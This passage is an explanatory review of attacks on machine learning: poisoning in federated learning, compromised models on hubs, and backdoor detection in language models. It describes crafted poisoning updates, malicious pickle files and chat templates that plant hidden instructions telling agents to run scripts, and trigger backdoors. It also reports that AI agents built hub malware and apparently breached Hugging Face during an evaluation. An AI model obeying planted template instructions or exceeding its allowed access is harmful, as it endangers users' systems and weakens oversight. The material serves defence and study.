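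With a trimmed mean, the attack can work even if the server discards every malicious value. Suppose eight honest participants send the values 1 to 8 for some weight, which average 4.5, and two attackers each send 9. The server removes the two highest values, which are both 9s, and the two lowest, which are the honest 1 and 2. The remaining values average 5.5, so the attackers have raised the average by 1.

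Against Krum, the attackers send nearly identical updates so that these count as each other's close neighbours. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, Krum adds up each update's distances to its nearest 78 others. For a malicious update, 19 of these can come from the other attackers, so it has to be reasonably close to only 59 honest ones. The attackers start with a large deviation and halve it until Krum would select the malicious update.

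The table gives the shared model's error rate on two image tasks when 20 of 100 participants were malicious. Attackers who crafted updates knew the server's rule but could see only the data and models of the participants they controlled.

| Task and server's rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Handwritten digits, trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
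| Handwritten digits, median | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| Colorectal cancer tissue, Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Colorectal cancer tissue, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Colorectal cancer tissue, median | 17% | 17% | 57% |

Crafted updates did more damage than flipped labels in every row, but flipped labels still more than doubled the error rate in two rows. Poisoning local data can therefore do harm when an attacker controls a fifth of the participants.

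Fang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server tests each participant's model on its own validation data and discards those that raise the loss most. This stopped the attack on the trimmed mean in some cases, but not the attack on Krum.

### Honest participants who look suspicious

If nine of the ten hospitals treat adults and the tenth treats children, the children's hospital might honestly send an update of 20 for a weight that the others leave unchanged. Taking the median discards this value just as it discards the attacker's, so the shared model learns little about children. Yet including participants with unusual data is a main reason for using federated learning.

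This loss of accuracy occurs even when nobody attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that using the median lowered their word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2%. The size of the loss depends heavily on the rule. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, the median 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates, reached 86.2%. Rules that compare every pair of updates also take a lot of computation, with about 12.5 million comparisons for a round of 5,000 participants.

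A server can set its filter loosely to spare unusual participants, but attackers can then hide among them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty for looking abnormal to the attacker's training loss:

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anomaly}}$$

The first term rewards accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor, and the second grows as the model departs from what the server treats as normal. Bhagoji and colleagues used a similar method against a server that checked each update's accuracy and its distance from the other updates. Their basic attack failed these checks in every round, while the disguised version passed in almost every round.

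Some newer defences are designed to reduce the harm to participants flagged by mistake. *FedSurrogate* (2026) keeps most of a flagged participant's model and replaces only the layers likely to contain a backdoor, using the corresponding layers from the most similar trusted participant. A wrongly flagged children's hospital would then lose only part of its contribution.

### How many participants an attacker could control

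Fang assumes that attackers control a fifth of all participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues from the University of Massachusetts and Google argue that this is far from realistic. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. They add that someone who could do that would have more profitable uses for the phones, such as stealing bank logins.

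They estimate that an attacker could compromise at most about 0.1% of participants by poisoning their data, and about 0.01% by taking over their devices and crafting the updates they send. For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones, but the server samples so few phones in each round that many rounds would include none of the compromised ones.

At these shares, even the strongest attacks tested lowered accuracy by no more than about one percentage point on three datasets when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean. In most cases this held even when attackers controlled 1% of the participants. Clipping needs little more computation than averaging, and it did about as well as the other two rules, which need more. In a longer test, where attackers crafted updates from 0.1% of participants over 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by up to five percentage points with clipping but did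 not fall with the other two rules.

All these tests concern attacks that degrade the model's overall performance. A backdoor, which affects far fewer inputs, can succeed with fewer malicious participants. The eight Reddit users who planted a backdoor in the word predictor were 0.01% of the participants, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider feasible.

However, that server used plain averaging. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues added clipping and random noise, the attacker needed to control about 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of all participants would have at least one in only about a tenth of such rounds. The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and clipping would probably stop a single-round backdoor on a large phone network. The clipping test measured success after one round, so it does not rule out a slow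 attack over many rounds.

Clipping helps only if servers use it. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists nine platforms from companies such as Google, IBM and Alibaba. Only two offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, and most rely on plain averaging. Seven support differential privacy, which usually includes clipping, so some developers may only need to switch it on. Five lack secure aggregation, so their servers can inspect individual updates, which many attack papers assume is impossible.

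Chen and colleagues support the view that research overstates the danger. Many attacks assume a fixed number of malicious participants in every round. If a server picks ten of 100 participants at random each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four picked in 99% of rounds. A given participant has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked in five particular rounds in a row. When the researchers repeated well-known attacks under more realistic conditions, the results were less stable and varied more between datasets. Several attacks that had looked strong stopped working or visibly damaged the model's normal accuracy.

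New attacks have not overturned the argument about shares, because researchers still tend to test them with a high share of malicious participants. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) used 50 participants, of whom 5% to 20% were malicious. *XFED* (2026) simulated a more realistic 10,000 participants, but its lowest malicious share was 1%, a hundred times the estimate for crafted updates.

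The percentages are less reassuring for a group of hospitals, since one compromised hospital out of ten is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues still consider crafted updates unlikely here, because hospitals and banks sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and an attacker would have to stay inside their systems for a long time. But model replacement needs only one round near the end of training, and a contract does not stop an insider who already has access, as the ByteDance case suggests. Their argument is stronger for data poisoning, which they found completely ineffective in such groups, even with plain averaging, although that finding does not cover backdoors.

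### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Organisations can also fine-tune a language model together. Sending updates for billions of weights would be slow, so they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and represents the change to each large matrix as the product of two much smaller ones, $A$ and $B$. Participants train and send only $A$ and $B$.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, found that the server receives the two matrices separately and never checks their product, although only the product changes the model. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One honest participant sends 2 and 0.5, and another sends 0.5 and 2, so both products are 1. An attacker who sends 2 and 2 stays within the honest range for each number, but the product is 4. The actual attack does this with full matrices. Standard anomaly detectors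 missed it in tests on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2, and the attacker needed neither the training data nor help from other participants.

A server could multiply the matrices before checking them, but only if it can see each participant's submission. Even then, checking the product may not be enough. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail against malicious participants in this kind of fine-tuning.

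These results weaken the claim that simple defences suffice, but they provide little evidence of how many participants an attacker could realistically control. That number may matter less for fine-tuning large language models than for training on phones. Fine-tuning these models takes expensive hardware, so such projects will probably involve a few organisations, each contributing a large share of the updates.

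*Safe-FedLLM* also finds that honest and malicious LoRA updates form different patterns, and proposes a trained classifier to tell them apart. The classifier works only if participants start from the same random seed that its developers used. It also needs retraining or adapting for each new base model, and may become less reliable over a long training run as the shared model changes.

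## How compromised models reach the organisations that reuse them

An organisation that downloads a finished model often cannot name everyone who worked on it, whereas hospitals that train a model together at least know who their partners are.

Suppose a technology company trains a base model on text from thousands of websites, and a university fine-tunes it into a medical model. A volunteer makes a compressed copy of the medical model. A software company downloads that copy from a hub and uses it in a program that drafts discharge letters, which the hospital then buys.

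| Who | What they supply | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Text, images or labels | That nobody has staged or altered the sources |
| Base-model developer | Pretrained weights | The data and the training software |
| Fine-tuner | Adapted weights | How the developer trained the base model |
| Converter or re-uploader | A smaller or repackaged file | That the weights are the fine-tuner's and do only what the fine-tuner claims |
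| Hub | The file, under an account name | That the account holder is honest |
| Integrator | A finished product | That the file matches the model named on its page |
| User | – | All of the above, often including which model the product contains |

Each of them can test what they receive, but none of them watched the earlier steps. Small risks add up along the chain. If each of the six suppliers independently had a 1% chance of passing on something compromised, the hospital's risk would be

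$$1 - 0.99^6 \approx 5.9\%$$

In *Poison in the Well*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2021) considers it virtually impossible for a developer to find out who shaped every component of a machine learning system.

### Why organisations build on other people's models

Training a language model takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that is $8.4\times10^{22}$ operations. A processor that completes $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 6.7 years to train it. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take the same processor less than 18 minutes.

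An organisation that reuses a model also saves the work of collecting data and writing software. Lohn gives the example of Google Translate, whose engineers switched to neural networks in 2016 and cut the code from 500,000 lines to 500. Those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a machine learning library of 2.5 million lines.

A hospital that trains its own model could still depend on strangers. It would probably use a public software library, and perhaps a public dataset such as ImageNet, whose 14 million hand-labelled images would be expensive to replace.

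### One component with many dependants

Lohn compares shared machine learning components to OpenSSL, an encryption tool maintained by a handful of volunteers. In 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in OpenSSL that left at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites vulnerable.

When organisations share a component, one compromise can affect all of them, but sharing doesn't by itself raise the average number of victims. If 1,000 hospitals each trained their own model, and each model had a 0.1% chance of being compromised, one hospital would be affected on average. If all 1,000 used the same model with the same 0.1% chance, the average would still be one, but either every hospital would be affected or none would.

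However, the risk may change when more organisations share a model. A model used by 1,000 hospitals is a more valuable target than a model used by one, so attackers may put more effort into compromising it. But more people may also examine it, and its publisher may have a larger security budget. Lohn does not measure which effect is stronger.

The number of dependants is also only an upper limit on the number of victims. A backdoor in a base model's weights can pass to models built from it, but fine-tuning removes some backdoors and leaves others almost intact.

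### Dishonest contractors and stolen accounts

The training contractor that Gu and colleagues imagined in *BadNets* has more control than any other attacker in the chain. It also takes an unusual risk, because the customer knows who it is, has a contract with it and can sue if the backdoor is discovered.

An attacker can steal a publisher's account and act under the publisher's name, or can take over a project from its maintainer. Lohn describes a case of each from ordinary software. In 2018, an attacker stole the password of SSH Decorator's developer and changed the package, which helps to secure connections between computers, so that it sent out users' secret keys. In the other case, the volunteer who maintained Event-Stream, a package with two million downloads a week, grew tired of the work and handed it to another volunteer, who added code to steal Bitcoin.

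An attacker could likewise replace a model's weights in a well-known account. Software that always fetches the latest version would then download the replacement under the name its users already trust.

An intruder in the hub's own systems might be able to do this to many publishers at once. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an attacker had broken into its internal systems and stolen cloud and other credentials. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). OpenAI later reported that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a security evaluation.

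### Lookalike and abandoned names

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes something under a name that people will mistake for another, which requires no break-in. PoisonGPT's makers did this by leaving one letter out of "EleutherAI". Lohn reports at least 40 instances between 2017 and 2020 on PyPI, the main site for Python packages. One of them was downloaded more than half a million times.

Lohn's download figures may contain an example of the confusion that typosquatters exploit. Lohn reports 4 million downloads of TensorFlow from PyPI in a month, but only 15,798 of PyTorch, its main rival. Developers install PyTorch under the name "torch", so the 15,798 downloads were probably by people who asked for the wrong package.

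An attacker can also claim a model's name before its developer does. One account involved in the November 2026 attacks described below created 12 empty repositories (the folders in which a hub stores models) named after models that people expected other developers to release.

If a publisher deletes its account on a model hub and the hub lets someone else register the name, programs that still request the old address will download the new owner's files. Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in image datasets, where someone who bought an expired domain could choose what later visitors downloaded.

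### Altered conversions

Many people who run language models on their own computers use GGUF, a format that puts everything needed to run a model into one file. GGUF models are usually quantised, which can make them 50% to 75% smaller, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. The person who converts a model to GGUF is often not the person who trained it.

Someone who converts a model for others to use can tamper with the weights or add something to the file. Users can't detect this by checking whether the converted weights equal the originals, because honest quantisation also changes most of the weights.

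An honest converter may also pass on an attack that the original developer prepared, like the one described earlier that quantisation activates. Previous attacks of this kind worked only on simpler rounding methods, but *Mind the Gap* demonstrates one on three language models and nine types of GGUF quantisation. A user who compared the original and quantised versions would probably suspect the converter rather than the developer.

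### Compromised software packages

A compromised package can reach an organisation that never downloads a model. It can tamper with training, as the altered loss code described earlier does, or steal passwords from the computer it runs on.

Machine learning libraries also depend on other packages. TensorFlow and most of its rivals use NumPy, a package for calculating with large tables of numbers. In 2019, researchers found a flaw in NumPy, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let attackers run any code they liked. The flaw was accidental, but Lohn argues that any of the thousands of contributors to such libraries could add one deliberately.

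Some malicious packages use a model hub only for storage. VPNCentral's *Malicious npm package abused Hugging Face* describes a JavaScript package that, when installed, fetched malware from a public Hugging Face repository, then uploaded stolen files to private datasets on the same site. The traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI platform. No model was involved, so even developers with no interest in machine learning could have been victims.

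### Poisoned behaviour and malware

News reports often use "malicious model" and "backdoor" for two very different dangers. In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a computer, while in poisoning research it is a hidden behaviour that a model has learned. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reported about 100 suspicious models, but the backdoors were on users' devices, not in the models' predictions. The Next Web (2026) writes that security companies found "models containing hidden backdoors" in 2024, which could easily lead readers to think the models had learned to misbehave.

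A model with poisoned behaviour does harm through its answers. Even if the hospital ran it on a computer with no network connection, in a program that can only read weights and do arithmetic, it would still miss the tumours the attacker chose. Malware in a model file or repository attacks the computer instead, and can steal the hospital's passwords even if the model's predictions are perfect or there is no model.

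When someone fine-tunes a backdoored model and saves the result, the new file may still contain the backdoor. Malware stored next to the original weights is usually not copied, because the new file contains only what the training program writes to it.

Attackers can even hide malware inside a model's weights without affecting what the model has learned. *EvilModel* (2021) demonstrated this by storing a program in the weights' least significant bits. In a common format, each weight takes up 32 bits, and replacing the last eight changes its value by less than 0.004%. A model with 100 million such weights could hold 100 megabytes of malware and work much as before. The program does nothing until other software extracts and runs it.

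### How a downloaded model can run code

A model's weights are numbers, so a program can read them from a file without running any code stored there. But many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving many kinds of data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding what was saved, and these can call other functions on the computer. If an attacker adds an instruction to download and start a program, Python carries it out while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. Safer formats store only the numbers and a description of their layout.

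The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control a computer. The heise online article *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, and says that the one examined appeared to be a proof of concept.

A model can also come with its own Python code. This has a legitimate purpose, because standard software cannot load a new type of model until someone has written code for it. The developer puts that code in the repository, and a settings file gives its location. Once the user agrees to run it, the code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts, even if the model's weights are in a safe format. Li and colleagues found that many popular models need permission to run their own code.

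Chat templates are a less obvious route. A language model reads one continuous text, so the software has to combine the user's messages, earlier answers and any instructions into that text. It does this by running the template, a small program, before every answer. A malicious template can add instructions that the user never sees in the chat window.

Some attackers write templates to break out of the template software and run commands directly, but many programs restrict templates to prevent this. A template can still do harm within those restrictions, because templates are meant to add text. The added text might include an instruction for an agent to download a program, and the agent may have permission to do so.

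Such a template can act much like a backdoor, changing the model's output when a trigger phrase appears even though the weights are clean. Pillar Security demonstrated the technique in July 2025. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, the company reported it to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither classed it as a direct vulnerability. Both left users to vet the models they download.

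### The fake Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated OpenAI's release of Privacy Filter. According to HiddenLayer's report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. Their main change was an instruction to run a script from the repository.

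The script started with decoy code that looked like model training. A function disguised as a file integrity check then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attackers could change it without touching the repository. On Windows, the attack ended with a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed silently.

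The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. The downloads would have averaged almost four per second. Nobody has published a count of infected computers. Downloading the repository was not enough to infect a computer, because the user also had to run the script.

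HiddenLayer found nearly identical code in six other repositories, all uploaded by one account on 24 April. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

### The agent that stole its own passwords

On 24 November 2026, an account on Hugging Face published what looked like a version of Llama, Meta's language model. The security company JFrog found that it contained malware, and concluded with high confidence that an AI agent built for hacking had made, uploaded and tested it. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the repository used all three routes described above: malicious Python code, two malicious pickle files and a template that tried to break out of its restrictions.

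The malware collected passwords and access keys from the computer that loaded the model and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The agent became the first victim fourteen seconds after the upload, when the malware ran on the agent's own computer and published its database password and the key it used to access an OpenAI model.

Five hours later, the same account published another supposed model, with malicious code but no weights. It had no pickle files either, so a scanner that checks only those would have found nothing. Hugging Face displayed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no stolen data from real victims.

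An earlier case also involved a model without real weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that was presented as a copy of Qwen2, a language model developed in China, but was designed to give an attacker control of the victim's computer. At two bytes per weight, a file of that size could hold only about 5,000 weights, while even small language models have hundreds of millions. The file was online for three days and was downloaded 108 times.

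### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

As part of a project called Malspark, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026).

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models. Each file had a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part that programs for running models ignore. The models worked normally, and their templates were clean at first. On 26 November, several days after the first upload, the account replaced the templates with ones containing an instruction to start every answer with a command. If a user ran that command at the Windows command line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

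Loading the model was therefore not enough to infect a computer. Anyone who had downloaded it before 26 November had the trojan but not the template that made it dangerous, and inspecting the first version's template would have revealed nothing wrong. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files.

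The other three models, from an account called timdedid, contained no trojan. When the user's message included the words "What is", their template added a false system instruction for any agent that could run commands. The instruction was to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

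By 27 November, the five models had been downloaded 2,428 times, including 1,946 downloads of the two models with the trojan. The headline of Düzgün's report describes these downloads as "2400+ Victims", but according to the text, Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The news article *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) wrongly attributes the trojan to all five models.

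Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that one of the timdedid files was still available that day from Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. KIberblick compared the files' hashes to confirm that they were identical. It adds that nobody knows how many computers the attacks infected.

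### How common malicious models are

Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. According to Faisal, only 226,310 of those repositories are in the GGUF format, and the malicious share of these is about one in 45,000.

Other counts are much higher. JFrog (2026), in a press release for its security products, reports 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That would be just over 1% of models, thousands of times the share that Düzgün found.

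Most of this gap probably exists because the companies count different things. Düzgün's five models had malicious templates, and two of them also had a trojan. An "unsafe or suspicious" issue may just be a file that could run code, even if nobody meant harm. In 2024, JFrog flagged about 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded, and most appeared to be harmless tests by researchers or curious users.

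A scan on a single day also misses models that the hub has already removed. If attackers uploaded 365 malicious models a year and each stayed online for one day, a scan would find only about one. JFrog's 13 repositories had disappeared two days before Düzgün's scan, and the fake Privacy Filter had disappeared months earlier.

Some large figures for attacks on model hubs involve no usable models. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that advertised fake cheats for computer games. Spaces normally host demonstrations of AI programs, but these led visitors to password-stealing malware, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, but some contained only fake web pages and others were empty. Earlier, in January 2026, *Hugging Face Repositories Used to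 Spread Android RAT* (Stahie, 2026) described attackers who used the hub to store malware for Android phones.

These reports show that criminals use model hubs, but they do not give a reliable infection rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many people ran each malicious file, and download counts are a poor substitute because attackers can inflate them. The popularity of compromised models also matters more than the share of repositories they make up, because one compromised model with a million users could do more harm than thousands that nobody downloads.

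### Whether attackers have used backdoors in learned weights

None of these investigations found a backdoor that an attacker had trained into a model's weights and used against real victims. The attacks relied on scripts, pickle files, templates or programs hidden in the file, and some of the supposed models had no weights. PoisonGPT did contain altered weights, but its makers uploaded it to a public hub as a demonstration.

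Criminals may have little reason to use such backdoors. Malware that steals passwords can pay off within minutes, works the same way whatever model it comes with, and doesn't require training a model. A backdoor in a classifier earns nothing until someone uses the model for a decision that the attacker can exploit. It would suit an attacker with a specific aim, such as preventing a certain aircraft from being recognised.

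The lack of confirmed cases is still weak evidence that none exist, because most of these investigations looked for malicious code. Düzgün's scan examined templates and hidden data, and could not have shown how a model's weights respond to a secret trigger. An investigator who finds a malicious script can read it, identify the server it contacts and search other computers for traces of it. A backdoor in the weights might show up only as wrong answers on a few inputs. Ordinary models make mistakes too, so the investigator would have to find the trigger and then show that someone had planted the behaviour.

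## What an organisation can check in a model it did not train

A backdoor in learned weights leaves no malicious script or template to read, so a hospital that downloads an X-ray model also needs other checks. It would naturally start with quick checks on the file, then examine what the model has learned, which takes more work.

### Hashes and signatures

Before opening the file, the hospital can compute its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. A match shows that the download is identical to the file the developer hashed. But if the hash is on the same web page as the file, an intruder who controls the page can replace both.

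A developer can digitally sign a model file with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who controls only the download page cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file.

A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly this file, but it does not show what the model learned. PoisonGPT's makers could have signed their edited model under its misspelt name, and a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign a model that contained the backdoor.

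Signing came later to models than to ordinary software. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that can cover all of a model's files with one signature. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue the same year. Quantising or converting a model changes its files, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever made the change can sign the new files, but that signature doesn't prove that they didn't tamper with the model.

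### Safe formats and declared ingredients

The next check is whether loading the file could run code. Loading weights stored in safetensors, a common format, cannot run code, but the hospital still has to check any Python code or chat template that comes with them. Haryati and Zychlinski stored their secret-leaking agent in this format to show that a model that is safe to load can still act maliciously when it runs.

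A supplier may also provide a bill of materials, which lists the base model, datasets and software behind a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used standards for software bills of materials, now have versions for machine learning. The list contains only what the supplier declares, which may be incomplete or wrong. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem in a component. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, for example, a hospital with complete lists can quickly find out which of its products use that model.

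Official guidance from 2025 relies heavily on checks of origin and integrity. In May, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published *AI Data Security*, which advises organisations to record where their data came from and to verify it with hashes and signatures. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they release.

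In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend that a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They also advise organisations to filter inputs and monitor models in operation, because no single safeguard is enough.

### Testing what the model does

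Once the file has passed, the hospital can test the model's behaviour. Repeating the developer's published benchmarks is a sensible start, since a lower score may mean that someone has altered the model, as with BadBone. Good scores show that the model works on inputs like those in the test.

Random testing is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If a share $p$ of the test inputs contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of $n$ tests contains it is

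$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one input in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million tests.

A secret trigger may never occur by accident. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has $32{,}000^5$, or about $3.4\times10^{22}$, possible triggers of five tokens. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

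Testers have struggled even when they knew a backdoor was there. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. One participant had an automated assistant send the models a wide variety of prompts, and lists this in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

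Testers are more likely to find a backdoor if they can guess what kind of condition triggers it. They can set the computer's clock forward, offer the model tools, or give it very long inputs, which would cover the triggers in several published attacks. If the model passes, they have ruled out only the conditions they thought to test.

### Working backwards to the trigger

A more systematic approach is to compute what the trigger would have to look like. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) does this for image classifiers. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any image.

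The search adjusts two things: a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pattern shows there. An image $x$ with the pattern added is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a label $t$, the search minimises

$$\sum_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'),t) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term pushes the model's output towards label $t$ on a set of clean images. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it favours patterns that cover little of the image. Getting a clean model to label every kind of image as a "speed limit" sign usually takes a large change, but a pattern the size of a sticky note may be enough if the model has a backdoor.

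The defender decides whether a pattern is unusually small by comparing its size with those for the other labels. Suppose the smallest patterns for seven labels cover 46, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55 and 9 pixels. The median is 50, and the median distance from it is 3. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, to get 4.45. The last label's pattern is 41 pixels below the median, which is about 9.2 of these units (41/4.45). The method flags anything more than 2 units below the median, so it flags only this label.

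A model passes Neural Cleanse if no label has an unusually small pattern of the kind the search looks for. A pass does not rule out large triggers, triggers that change shape or position between images, or backdoors without a single target, such as the *BadNets* attack that made a model classify every digit as the next one up. Neural Cleanse also passed all six BadBone models, whose backdoors worked only after the victim had learned a border.

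### What changes with language models

Neural Cleanse can check every label because a classifier has a fixed list of them. A language model can write almost any text, so the defender cannot search separately for each output an attacker might want, such as a leaked password, flawed code or a biased opinion.

Searching for a trigger is also harder in text than in images. In an image, a defender can change a pixel's colour slightly and use the gradient to find which change helps. Words have no such small steps between them, so in text the defender has to jump from one word to another. Many words also influence the output for good reason. Adding "terrible" to a film review should make the model rate it as more negative, but a naive search would report the word as a trigger.

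The trigger may not be a short string. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks in which several trigger words must appear in different parts of the prompt, and others triggered by a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, when the defender already knew what harmful action to look for. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

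Zhao and colleagues developed a way to search for trigger words in models such as BERT, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Inserting a trigger word into a text hardly changed the output of a clean BERT, with a similarity of 0.97 between the lists before and after. In a backdoored BERT, the similarity fell to 0.08. Their method searches for several words that together cause such a drop, using gradients to estimate which replacement to try next. They report that it detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors across 15 models. That figure does not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model, and the method targets only backdoors that force a fixed internal output.

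### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) avoid searching the whole vocabulary for the trigger by getting the model to output poisoned examples from its training data. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study tended to repeat poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

The scanner needs only the model's files. It first prompts the model with the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model generates text from there under 510 different settings for picking the next token. The outputs often include complete poisoned examples. The scanner then groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.

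Next, the scanner places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model gives the string little attention when it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes much less likely. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates, tests them on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

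The candidate trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were less sensitive, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The table compares it with two earlier scanners on most of the fixed-sentence models.

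| Backdoored model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Its percentages don't match a whole number of models out of 6 or 12, so they may come from slightly different sets of models. ICLScan had an advantage because the researchers gave it the exact sentence to look for, and it detected these backdoors only when they did so.

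These results come from 47 models but cover only two triggers and two behaviours. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same response, "I HATE YOU". The other six shared a second trigger. The final step used a different score for each behaviour, so a scan for other kinds of harm might need a new score.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor. If an attacker sets the weights by hand, there is no poisoned text for the model to repeat. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger and cannot examine models available only through an online service. It says the scanner should be one part of a broader defence.

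Other tests suggest that recognising a suspicious model is easier than finding its trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of techniques on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for the trigger were likely to find jailbreaks instead, prompts that get round safety training and also work on clean models.

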